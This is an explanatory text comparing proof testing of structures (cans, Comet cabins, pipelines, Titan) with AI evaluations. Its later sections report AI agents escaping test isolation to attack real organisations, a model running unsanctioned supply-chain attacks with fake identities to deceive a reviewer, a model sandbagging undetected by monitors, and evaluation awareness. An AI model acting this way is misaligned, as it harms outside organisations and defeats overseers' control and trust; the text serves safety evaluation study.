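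Collecting more measurements does not remove the need for a law relating them to failure. *Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses* (Schneider, 2026) sets out what engineers need to judge a structure's safety from measurements such as its vibrations: models of how damage develops, how damage changes the vibrations, and how the damaged structure would fail, along with an estimate of the errors in both the measurements and the models. In a simulation of a steel frame with fatigue cracks at its welds, different patterns of damage produced similar vibrations, so new measurements narrowed the possible patterns but could not always distinguish between them.

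### Poking thin shells

The failure point of a thin shell under compression is especially hard to estimate because the shell can collapse abruptly. To avoid depending on knockdown factors, researchers have recently looked for a warning sign of collapse by pushing gently on the side of a loaded shell.

A drinks can under a moderate weight collapses if its side is pushed in hard enough. The push needed gets smaller as the weight increases, and reaches zero at the can's own buckling load. Thompson, Hutchinson and Sieber (2017), in *Probing shells against buckling*, discuss early experiments on cans by Virot and colleagues, who suggested tracking the greatest sideways force as the weight increases.

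Abramian, Virot and colleagues (2020), in *Nondestructive Prediction of the Buckling Load of Imperfect Shells*, turned this suggestion into a test. They compressed an empty can, usually with about 600 newtons, and pushed a small steel ball slowly into its side. When the force on the ball peaked, they withdrew the ball, and the can sprang back unharmed. They repeated the push, increasing the compression by about 25 newtons each time, until the peak force fell below 0.3 newtons. They then drew a straight line through the peaks and extended it to zero to predict the buckling load. For one can the prediction was 893 newtons, and the can collapsed at 887. If the peaks on this can followed the line exactly, the last push took place at nearly 90% of the collapse load.

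The experimenters tested 38 cans, whose buckling loads ranged from 761 to 1,108 newtons. One fragile can collapsed during its first loading, before they could probe it. The prediction errors had a standard deviation of 6.9%. The experimenters had drilled a 1 mm hole in each can to encourage buckling to start nearby, and among the cans where it did, the standard deviation was only 2.7%. The method failed when they pushed more than about a centimetre from the hole.

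Probing the wrong place can produce a dangerous error. In *Hitting the mark*, Cuccia, Kumar Yadav and colleagues (2023) pressed a large dimple into cans and filmed where buckling began. Larger dimples tended to determine where the can buckled, but according to a conference abstract, *Universal Features of Buckling Initiation in Thin Shells*, other flaws sometimes made it buckle far from the dimple. Probing at the dimple then overestimated the can's strength.

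Domes have the same problem. In *Probing the buckling of pressurized spherical shells*, Abbasi, Yan and Reis (2021) tested small silicone domes with a single dimple. Probing could reveal the buckling pressure if it was close enough to the dimple, but further away it deformed only the defect-free material around the probe. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a dome probed far from its defect resisted almost like a perfect one until it buckled, when the resistance dropped to zero without any warning in the earlier readings.

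So the tester needs to find the weak spot first. Cuccia, Serlin and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Localized Failure Mechanism for Real Cylindrical Shells*, scanned the surfaces of three ordinary cans, with no added hole or dimple, and used a computer model to calculate where each would buckle. Probing at those spots predicted all three buckling loads to within 1%. The calculation required extremely accurate scans, and such calculations are also sensitive to how the testing machine holds the ends. Watching the surface may be a simpler way to find the weak spot, because a small dent was already clearly visible in the cans at about 60% of the buckling load.

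The growth of this dent followed a simple law. The deformation still to come was proportional to the square root of the load still to come:

remaining deformation ∝ √(buckling load − present load)

If the remaining deformation is 4 units at 84% of the buckling load, it is 2 units at 96% and 1 unit at 99%. In principle, a tester could use this pattern to estimate the buckling load without touching the shell. But half of the deformation after 84% occurs in the last 4% of the load, so the clearest evidence appears close to buckling.

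Simulations by Yang and Schneider (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, suggest that the pattern may vary between flaws. They modelled a cylinder with one smooth dent and no other flaws, and varied the dent's depth and width. A slight change in the dent could switch the shell from one kind of buckling to another, and at some widths the buckling threshold jumped. A larger dent sometimes weakened the shell less than a smaller one. When the dent was as deep as the wall was thick, and the cylinder was squeezed half as far as the classical theory allows, the shell buckled only if the dent's width was between 0.82 and 0.99 times a reference length. An inspector who rejected only the largest dents could therefore pass a weaker shell.

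With some dents, the simulated shell buckled when the dimple shifted to one side instead of just deepening. The dimple's depth need not follow the square-root law before that kind of failure, so a tester who measured only the depth might not predict it. Cuccia and colleagues found square-root growth in every can they examined, but they examined only a handful. Real shells also have many flaws, whereas the simulated shell had a single dent.

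## Harm done by the test itself

The drinks cans in the probing experiments sprang back unharmed after each push, but the overload in a proof test can weaken the item or strengthen it in a way that misleads the testers. If the item breaks, it can also injure people and damage property nearby.

### How an overload changes metal

A metal part can contain *residual stresses*, which are present even when no load acts on it. An overload changes them by making a small area yield, so that this area no longer quite fits the metal around it when the load comes off.

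Suppose that the metal at the corner of an opening yields at 300 MPa, and that the service load produces 250 MPa there. Testers apply twice the service load. If the corner stayed elastic it would reach 500 MPa, but it yields and remains at about 300 MPa while it stretches. When the testers remove the load, the stress falls by the full 500 MPa:

300 − 500 = −200 MPa

The stress is negative because the surrounding metal now squeezes the stretched corner, putting it in compression. Under the next service load, the corner reaches only −200 + 250 = 50 MPa. Its stress still varies by 250 MPa in each cycle, but most of that range is compression, which holds cracks shut. Fatigue cracks therefore start and grow much more slowly.

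A smaller overload lowers the corner's stress in service much less. At 1⅓ times the service load, the elastic stress would be 333 MPa. The corner would be left at −33 MPa after unloading and would reach 217 MPa in service, not far below the original 250 MPa.

Yielding during a proof test can also do harm by turning protective compressive residual stress into tension. Chell and colleagues describe this in places where the proof load compresses metal that already contains compressive residual stress. For example, suppose the metal starts at −100 MPa and yields at −300 MPa, and the proof load would add −400 MPa if the metal did not yield. Yielding limits the stress to −300 MPa, and removing the load then adds 400 MPa, leaving the metal at +100 MPa.

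Welding leaves tension as high as the yield stress near the weld. Smith, in *An Analysis of a 100 te Storage Vessel*, notes that a proof test can relieve some of this tension by making the metal yield locally. For a liquefied petroleum gas tank, he calculated that weld metal could tolerate a 92 mm crack at operating pressure if the tank had received stress-relief treatment, but only a 25 mm crack if it had not, even after the first loadings had evened out the stresses. A proof test is therefore a poor replacement for the treatment.

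### The Comet's test cabin

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service in May 1952. At cruising height, the difference between the pressure in its cabin and the pressure outside, which engineers called P, was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (0.57 bar), about 50% more than in other airliners. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and to have a strength of at least 2P.

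De Havilland designed the cabin for 2½P and tested sections of it to 2P. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), both the company and the Air Registration Board, which set the requirements, believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

By 1953 engineers had begun to doubt that a strength test was enough. De Havilland repeatedly applied the working pressure to the front section of cabin that it had already overloaded. The skin failed at the corner of a window after about 18,000 applications. The company wanted a life of about 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made many more than 800, so the margin looked ample.

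On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. On 8 April, G-ALYY crashed near Naples after 900 such flights. The Royal Aircraft Establishment then put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a water tank and simulated flights. Its cabin tore at a window corner after 3,060 real and simulated flights in total, a sixth of the number the test section had withstood.

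Investigators estimated the stress at the window corner as 43,000 pounds per square inch (about 300 MPa) at the working pressure (P). De Havilland objected that the stress at 2P would then have been 86,000 pounds per square inch, about 30% more than the alloy could bear, yet the test section had survived 2P. The court's technical assessors replied that the metal at the corners had yielded instead of breaking. The test section had been loaded twice to 2P and nearly twenty times to smaller overloads, which would have greatly reduced the stress at its corners in the later fatigue test. G-ALYU had never been loaded above 1⅓P.

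The court called this "at any rate a partial explanation" and said there could be no direct proof. The test section also differed from a complete cabin in having a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which might have changed the stresses around them. Chance variation matters too, since nominally identical structures can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more. The three aircraft differed by a factor of 3.4, well within that range. But the test section lasted 20 times as long as G-ALYY, a difference that chance alone explains less convincingly.

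R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier overloads might lengthen the test section's life. He thought 18,000 applications were enough to allow for any such effect, and the court found this reasonable given what engineers knew then. To predict the life of the weakest aircraft, he would have had to divide the test result by 20.

G-ALYP had also passed a proof test, in which testers raised its cabin pressure to 1⅓P after a door repair in November 1953. The cabin burst two months and 474 flying hours later, which is roughly 170 flights at the aircraft's average flight length. The test had shown that the cabin was strong enough that day, but nobody had calculated how long a crack that survived 1⅓P would take to become dangerous.

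The court recommended testing two complete cabins in future, one for strength and one for fatigue. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* quotes a 1956 British rule that required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been strength-tested. Engineers can deliberately overload parts to make them last longer. The court knew of this practice but saw "obvious difficulties, not to say dangers" in using it on a pressure cabin. The test result would apply to other cabins only if they all received the same treatment as the test cabin.

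### Pipelines that break below a pressure they have survived

Pipeline engineers fill a line with water and raise the pressure until they reach the target or a weak pipe bursts. After a burst they replace the pipe and start again. Sometimes another pipe then bursts at a lower pressure than it withstood the first time, which engineers call a *pressure reversal*.

In *Evaluating Stability of Defects*, the American pipeline engineer John Kiefner explains how a pressure test can weaken a pipe that survives it. In experiments, the steel behind a deep crack could start to tear at 91% of the pressure that would have burst the pipe outright. If the testers held the pressure steady, the tearing might stop, but above about 95% it continued until the pipe burst. If a different pipe bursts first, the pressure drops to zero and the crack closes. This crushes the stretched metal at the crack's tip, and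 the metal loses some of its ability to stretch again, so the tearing can resume at a lower pressure in the next test.

Kiefner describes a test of 237 miles (381 km) of old pipe, with a target pressure of 1,794 pounds per square inch (124 bar). In 47 cases, a pipe burst after an earlier burst had interrupted the test. In 19 of these, the pipe burst at a lower pressure than the line had already reached. The largest drop was 60 pounds per square inch, or about 3% of the target. He reports that such drops, called reversals, are fairly common at 1 or 2% in older lines with many similar defects, and that 5% is not unknown.

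He then fitted a normal distribution to the 47 differences. On average, the later burst came at a pressure 18 pounds per square inch higher than the previous maximum, with a standard deviation of 44. From this he estimated the chance that a line which had passed its test would burst at its operating pressure when operators next filled it:

| Test pressure ÷ operating pressure | Reversal needed to cause a burst in service | Estimated chance |
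|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 4% | 1 in 18 |
| 1.10 | 9% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1.18 | 15% | 1 in 170 million |
| 1.25 | 20% | 1 in 109 trillion |

The last figure appears to be miscalculated. A drop of 359 pounds per square inch is 8.5 standard deviations below the average, which would make the chance about 1 in 100,000 trillion. The published figure matches 7.7 standard deviations, which results from subtracting the average instead of adding it. The thousandfold error makes no practical difference, because 47 bursts on one pipeline cannot establish a probability anywhere near as small as either figure.

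Some welds have lost far more strength than this curve allows. *ERW and Flash Weld Seam Failures* (2012) describes seven poorly fused welds that ruptured at between 51 and 71% of the steel's specified yield strength. All had survived the manufacturer's test at 75 or 85%, and there was no evidence that cracks had grown in between. The weld that failed at 51% had therefore lost at least 32% of the strength it had shown in the test. The study suggests that pressure reversals may explain the failures. One guess is that a tear may have started during the manufacturer's test but not had time to finish, since these tests last only 5 to 10 seconds.

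The service record of pipelines is better evidence for a ratio of 1.25 than the figures in the trillions are. Kiefner cites a survey of 31 gas companies with 37,000 miles (60,000 km) of line tested to at least that ratio. None of the companies had seen an original manufacturing defect rupture after the test.

Kiefner and Maxey (2014), in *The Benefits and Limitations of Hydrostatic Testing*, advise that when a pipeline test is appropriate, it should use the highest pressure that doesn't cause numerous bursts. Other engineers argue that heavy tests damage pipelines and that testers should stop at about 90% of the specified yield strength. The table suggests a reason for Kiefner and Maxey's advice. A heavy test may damage the pipes that only just survive it, but the operating pressure is then far below the pressure they survived. A 5% reversal would cause a burst in service after a test at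 1.04 times the operating pressure, but not after one at 1.25 times.

Raising the test pressure also lengthens the time that the worst surviving defect would take to fail from fatigue. For one gas pipeline, Kiefner calculated that the worst manufacturing defect that could pass a test at 1.10 times the operating pressure would take 45 years to fail. If the operators let the pressure rise 5% too high once a year, the time fell to 24 years. After a test at 1.25 times the operating pressure, the same yearly mistake reduced the time only from 111 years to 96.

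Gas companies have argued that years of operation without a failure show that any remaining defects are harmless, even in lines that never had a proper test. Kiefner accepts this only if the pressure has stayed constant, which is rare. Each time the pressure drops and returns to its maximum, a crack that was close to failure can tear a little further.

### Titan's completed dives

OceanGate, the American operator of the submersible *Titan*, relied on a similar record. *Titan*, which had a carbon-fibre hull, took passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. The hull imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. The US Coast Guard published its report in August 2025, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its own in October.

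NTSB's *Titan Material Analysis* records that OceanGate made its first hull of this kind in 2017, found a crack in it before a dive in spring 2019 and retired it that year. *Titan* completed 13 dives to the *Titanic* wreck in two years with the second hull, according to the BBC.

Those dives were weaker evidence of the hull's safety than they seemed, because each loaded it only to its service load, a proof factor of 1. Under the fracture rule for proof tests, a hull can survive that load with damage almost large enough to make it fail at the same load, so surviving one dive guaranteed no margin for the damage to grow before the next. Even if every dive had been an independent trial on an unchanged hull, 13 successes in 13 dives would give 95% confidence only that at least 79% of dives would succeed. The hull was in fact changing, so the earlier dives were a worse guide to the later ones.

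NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) criticises OceanGate's engineering process and its analysis of the hull's sensor data. Fox News' *US Coast Guard releases underwater video footage of Titan submersible wreckage* quotes the board's finding that this process "failed to establish the actual strength and durability" of the hull. To measure these, the company would have had to test similar hulls to failure, one under a single rising load and another under repeated loads, as the Comet inquiry recommended for cabins.

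*Titan* carried strain gauges, which measured how the hull deformed, and acoustic sensors, which recorded the sounds of cracking. These instruments might have warned of a failure. As the submersible surfaced from dive 80, in 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, concluded that the hull had shifted in its frame. *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely Preventable* quotes the Coast Guard's finding that the hull's behaviour "had changed significantly after Dive 80". OceanGate's method of analysis did not reveal the change, and Rush ordered no further investigation before the next dive.

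The sound came from delamination, in which the layers of carbon fibre separate. FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB releases final report on Titan submersible implosion* reports the NTSB's finding that the hull delaminated after dive 80, deteriorated further after dive 82, and buckled locally on dive 88. The sensors had therefore recorded a warning eight dives before the implosion. A stop criterion like those for bridge tests could have kept *Titan* at the surface after dive 80 if someone had compared the readings with it.

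Parker and Prosser's finding that overloads did no detectable harm to carbon-fibre gas vessels does not apply to *Titan*'s hull. Gas pressure stretches a vessel's fibres, whereas deep water compresses a hull, and thin layers that have separated buckle far more easily than a solid wall.

### Water, gas and spinning discs

OceanGate's passengers were inside the submersible being tested. Engineers normally keep people away from a proof test and test pressure vessels with water to limit the energy a failure can release.

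Water hardly shrinks under pressure, so pumping it up to 100 bar takes little work. The energy stored is

pressure² × volume ÷ (2 × stiffness of water)

One cubic metre of water with a stiffness of 2,200 MPa stores 23 kilojoules (kJ) of energy when pressurised to 10 MPa (100 bar). If the wall splits, about 4.5 litres of water have to escape before the pressure is gone.

Air at the same pressure has been squeezed into a hundredth of its normal volume and pushes hard as it expands. If it expands too quickly to take in heat, it releases

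(pressure × volume ÷ 0.4) × [1 − (1/100)^0.286] = 25 × 0.73 = 18 MJ

A vessel filled with air for the test stores about 800 times as much energy as one filled with water, equivalent to about 4 kg of TNT. Testers who use water to reduce this danger still have to vent the vessel carefully, because trapped air filling just 1% of it stores about 180 kJ, eight times as much as all the water.

The *Fact Sheet* from PHMSA, the American pipeline regulator, warns that a pipe bursting during a gas test could endanger the people running the test. According to the court, a Comet cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and almost certainly destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. The investigators therefore filled the cabin with water and put it in a tank of water, so that the weight of the water inside would not distort it. When the cabin tore, the damage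 was small enough for de Havilland to repair, and the investigators could then measure the stresses around its windows.

Pressure tests can use water instead of gas to reduce the stored energy, but some tests have no such low-energy substitute. In an overspeed test, engineers spin a turbine disc faster than it will run in service, and the motion that loads the disc also gives it dangerous energy. Both the stress and the energy rise with the square of the speed, so running 10% too fast increases each by 21%. When the disc at Hinkley Point A broke up in such a test, the only protection was whatever stood in the fragments' way. Engineers therefore need a strong enclosure for these tests.

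### AI tests that reached real systems

Unless the developers train an AI model further, the numbers that determine its behaviour are the same after a test as before, so an evaluation cannot weaken a model as an overload can weaken a pipe. Harm to the surroundings is a greater concern, particularly in tests of hacking. In 2026, several such tests reached computers that were not part of the test.

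The largest known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a hacking evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

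A burst vessel is obvious at once, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own test. On 18 August the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) records that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

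Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

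The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour without harming anyone, because every target was simulated. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 28 September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, by tampering with software those targets relied on. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3% of runs. On real networks, more than a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's runs might have caused damage.

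Simulation is the closest equivalent in these tests to filling a vessel with water, and it lets evaluators watch a failure from beginning to end. It is a less exact substitute, because water applies the same pressure to a wall as gas does, while a simulated network may lack features of a real one and a model may recognise that it is in a test. A simulation is also safe only while it is sealed. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations resembled a water test with a large pocket of air left in the vessel, since the evaluators believed that the energy had been removed when it had not.

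Harm can also begin in training, before any formal evaluation. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

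These pauses limit further harm, but they also stop the measurements. When Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations, it stopped collecting results on how dangerous its newest models were. Pipeline engineers also have to stop testing after a burst, but they can replace one pipe and refill the line within days. An AI developer has to work out why its isolation failed and check every other test that relied on the same isolation.

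## What would count as a proof load for an AI system

A developer who can reliably isolate a model still has to decide how hard to push it. For a pressure vessel, the load is a pressure, and a gauge shows when it exceeds anything the vessel will meet in service. For an AI model, the load depends on which danger the developer is worried about. People might use the model to do harm, or the model might do harm on its own. A test that is a heavy overload for one danger may be a light load for the other.

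| | Misuse by people | The model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Effort spent on getting the model to do a dangerous task | A chance to do serious harm, with some reason to take it |
| Service load | The greatest effort that anyone who obtains the model could make | The most tempting real chance that the model will meet in use |
| Failure point | The effort at which the model does the task | The chance that the model takes |
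| Proof test | Testers make a greater effort than any attacker could | Testers offer a more tempting chance, but in simulation |
| Survival | The model still cannot do the task | The model leaves the chance alone |

### Pushing harder than an attacker could

In a misuse test, a model survives if it fails at the task. Suppose the best-funded attacker a developer has to consider could spend $50,000 on computing time. If evaluators spend $100,000 and the model still cannot do the task, the proof factor is 2, counting only money, and the failure point, where the model can do the task, is above $100,000.

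Unlike ordinary users, evaluators can also train the model further until it stops refusing and switch off its *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in one hacking evaluation to measure the model's underlying capability. If a model without refusals or classifiers cannot do a task even with good tools and a large budget, a customer typing into a chat window is very unlikely to get it to do so. This can be a true proof test because the load is higher than the service load.

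How far the proof load exceeds the service load depends on who can get hold of the model. Anyone who steals its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can remove the refusals just as the evaluators did. The evaluators then have no special access, and can exceed the service load only by having more money, skill or time than the attacker. A government's hackers may have more of all three. The same test could therefore have a proof factor of 5 for a model that people use through a website, and below 1 for a stolen copy.

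METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers, requires them to try to get a model to do a task before claiming that it cannot. They must make the kind of effort that a malicious person who had stolen the full weights and code might make, including training the model to attempt harmful tasks and connecting it to whatever tools would help most.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about the attackers. One of its thresholds concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns new types of weapon, for which Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Evaluators can easily push a model harder than a lone graduate could, but they would need people at least as skilled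 as the team to push it harder than the team could.

Testing an AI system against a given amount of effort is weaker evidence than testing a vessel against a given pressure. A vessel that holds 125 bar will also hold any lower pressure of the same kind, but evaluators who have spent $100,000 attacking a system have not tried every attack that $50,000 could fund, so an attacker may find a prompt or training method they missed. A proof factor in dollars therefore means little unless the evaluators have also covered the kinds of method that attackers are likely to use. ECSS's warning about pressure tests on hardware that carries other loads applies here too.

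The service load also keeps rising after the test, as people invent better tools and techniques for existing models. METR's template therefore calls for developers to repeat the evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the *effective compute* of the last one tested. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

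### Easier tasks and larger budgets

Evaluators can also overload a model by giving it a task that is easier than the dangerous one. METR recommends tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous ability, so that a model that can't do them very likely lacks it. If every route to a weapon requires a certain laboratory procedure, evaluators can test a harmless version of that procedure without anyone having to attempt the weapon.

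By the same reasoning, a task harder than the dangerous one is too light a load, because a model that fails it may still be able to do the dangerous task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nor the earlier model in the comparison solved any of Irregular's "Elite" hacking challenges. But OpenAI had concluded from other evidence that GPT-6 Astra was over its highest threshold for hacking ability.

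AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, shows that what a result proves depends on both the difficulty of the task and the budget. A model starts with access to the network but no password, and has to gain control of a fictional company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

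Zero Energy was in several ways easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automated protection but no human defenders, a standard Windows defence was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The two successes are therefore weaker evidence that the models could break into a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures despite these advantages strengthen the evidence that it could not.

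GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped each run at $200, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures, and the model would have looked much safer. Most criminal gangs could afford $429, so testing at a low budget is like testing the vessel to 80 bar when it has to work at 100. Earlier in 2026, AISI had found that raising compute limits changes how capable a model appears. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute regards its Zero Energy results as showing the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits.

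Unlike a pressure vessel, a model might fake its test result by hiding what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations and hide the fact, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI set out to make the model evade them, so the result shows that it can sandbag undetected, not that it is inclined to. Even so, the result makes a failed task weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the problem gets more serious as models improve. Evaluators can partly address it by training the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it was not using.

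### Opportunities that nobody can safely offer

A true proof test of a model's conduct would give it a real chance to do irreversible harm, more tempting than any it would meet in use. If the model failed, the harm would be done. Evaluators could instead offer real chances to do harm that they can undo, such as deleting a file they have secretly copied, but leaving the file alone would not show how the model would behave with more at stake.

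AISI came closer to a real test than it intended when it gave agents live internet access during a hacking exercise. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Accidents like this are a reason for evaluators to use simulated opportunities as surrogates for real ones.

The institute's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra is an example of an overload test in simulation. The evaluators gave the model a hacking task and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the runs that went wrong. The model proposed attacking a target outside the task, found a piece of third-party software, and wrote malicious code for it. It then created false identities. One submitted harmless improvements to win the human reviewer's trust, and others posted comments supporting it, until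 the reviewer accepted the malicious code.

GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did, although AISI ran it fewer times. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that some runs used up their budget at an early stage, often while the model was trying to create a false identity, so the true rates under these conditions may be higher.

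Some features of the test pushed the model harder than ordinary use would. Running it without classifiers was like testing a vessel with its relief valve shut. The summary of failed attempts may have made the permitted routes look hopeless. The model often asked for permission, and each time it got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then reduced the load by rewriting the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

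In one respect the load may have been too light, because nothing in the test was real. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, since the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*, and it could bias the result in either direction. A model acting to look good would attack less often in a simulation than in reality, while one that treated the test as an exercise might attack more often. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" that GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same outside a simulation.

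Hiding the signs is difficult. In another experiment, AISI put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and took steps to conceal where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators, and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite order

OpenAI ran its own overload test on the same two models. After the attack on Hugging Face, it took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack and added bait, in the form of surrounding security systems that a model could try to break into instead of solving its task. Its results in *Path to Astra* (2026) favour the newer model:

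| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bait test: tries to break into surrounding systems | 56% of tests | None |
| AISI's simulation: completes an attack outside the task | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks: flags for more serious misconduct | Baseline | About half the baseline |

GPT-6 Astra looks safer in OpenAI's results, but GPT-5.6 Sol looks safer in AISI's. One possible reason is that OpenAI used what it had learned from the Hugging Face incident to train GPT-6 Astra to respect security restrictions. The bait test may partly measure how well that fix worked, while AISI's simulation offered a different way to cheat.

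Proof testing assumes that a structure that holds one heavy load will also hold all lighter ones. Nobody has shown that temptations for an AI system can be ranked this way. A model might resist an obvious chance to break into a server but take a subtler one that looks to it more like ordinary work. Parnas and his co-authors raised a similar objection to interpolating between software tests.

Without a reliable order of temptations, evaluators must rely on sampling, which needs very large numbers of runs. By the zero-failure rule, 299 clean runs would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of misconduct is below about 1% in situations like those in the test. A model that carries out a million similar tasks could still misbehave nearly 10,000 times. OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks are a better sample of everyday work, but they apply only roughly the service load, and few of them are likely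 to have included a chance to do something irreversible.

Giving a model more time and better tools seldom makes its best performance worse, so misuse tests can be roughly ordered by effort. A proof load therefore applies fairly well to misuse. For conduct it is closer to an analogy, and a simulated overload is most useful when the model fails it. GPT-6 Astra's attacks revealed a weakness that somebody could then work on. If it had made none, the test would not have shown whether the model was trustworthy, had recognised the simulation, or had not met the right temptation.

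### Margins in company and EU rules

Developers rarely state a proof factor. More often, they set a warning level below the capability threshold and plan to act when a model reaches the warning level. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic specified the gap between the two in terms of effective compute. It planned to evaluate its models again at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to set the warning level so that a model that had not reached it could undergo a sixfold increase before reaching the threshold.

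Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute shows no warning signs. The threshold should then be above 600 units, and the next evaluation is due by 400, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover errors.

Anthropic had expressed the buffer in compute, but the threshold was a level of ability, and no reliable law connected the two. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions because "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, so the scores that any buffer would start from may have been too low. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but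 said it might need quantitative predictions later.

In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic replaced the number with a judgement. As the policy stood in 2025, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, it calls for a strong argument that the risk is low and publishes a report on its risks every three to six months. It gives no numerical buffer, and explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

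Some of the caution is now built into the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies once AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes catastrophe much more likely, even if nobody has demonstrated that ability. Its threshold for automated research is much further away. It applies when a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when AI research by AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder precautions, which would bring back something like a buffer.

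The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *alert thresholds*, which are results on early-warning evaluations that indicate a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level therefore depends on how often the company tests and how fast its models improve. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for hacking but had not reached the critical level, and said that it was speeding up its work on safeguards. An alert threshold is much like a stop criterion in a bridge test, except that Google continued developing models after reaching it, while a bridge tester would stop adding load.

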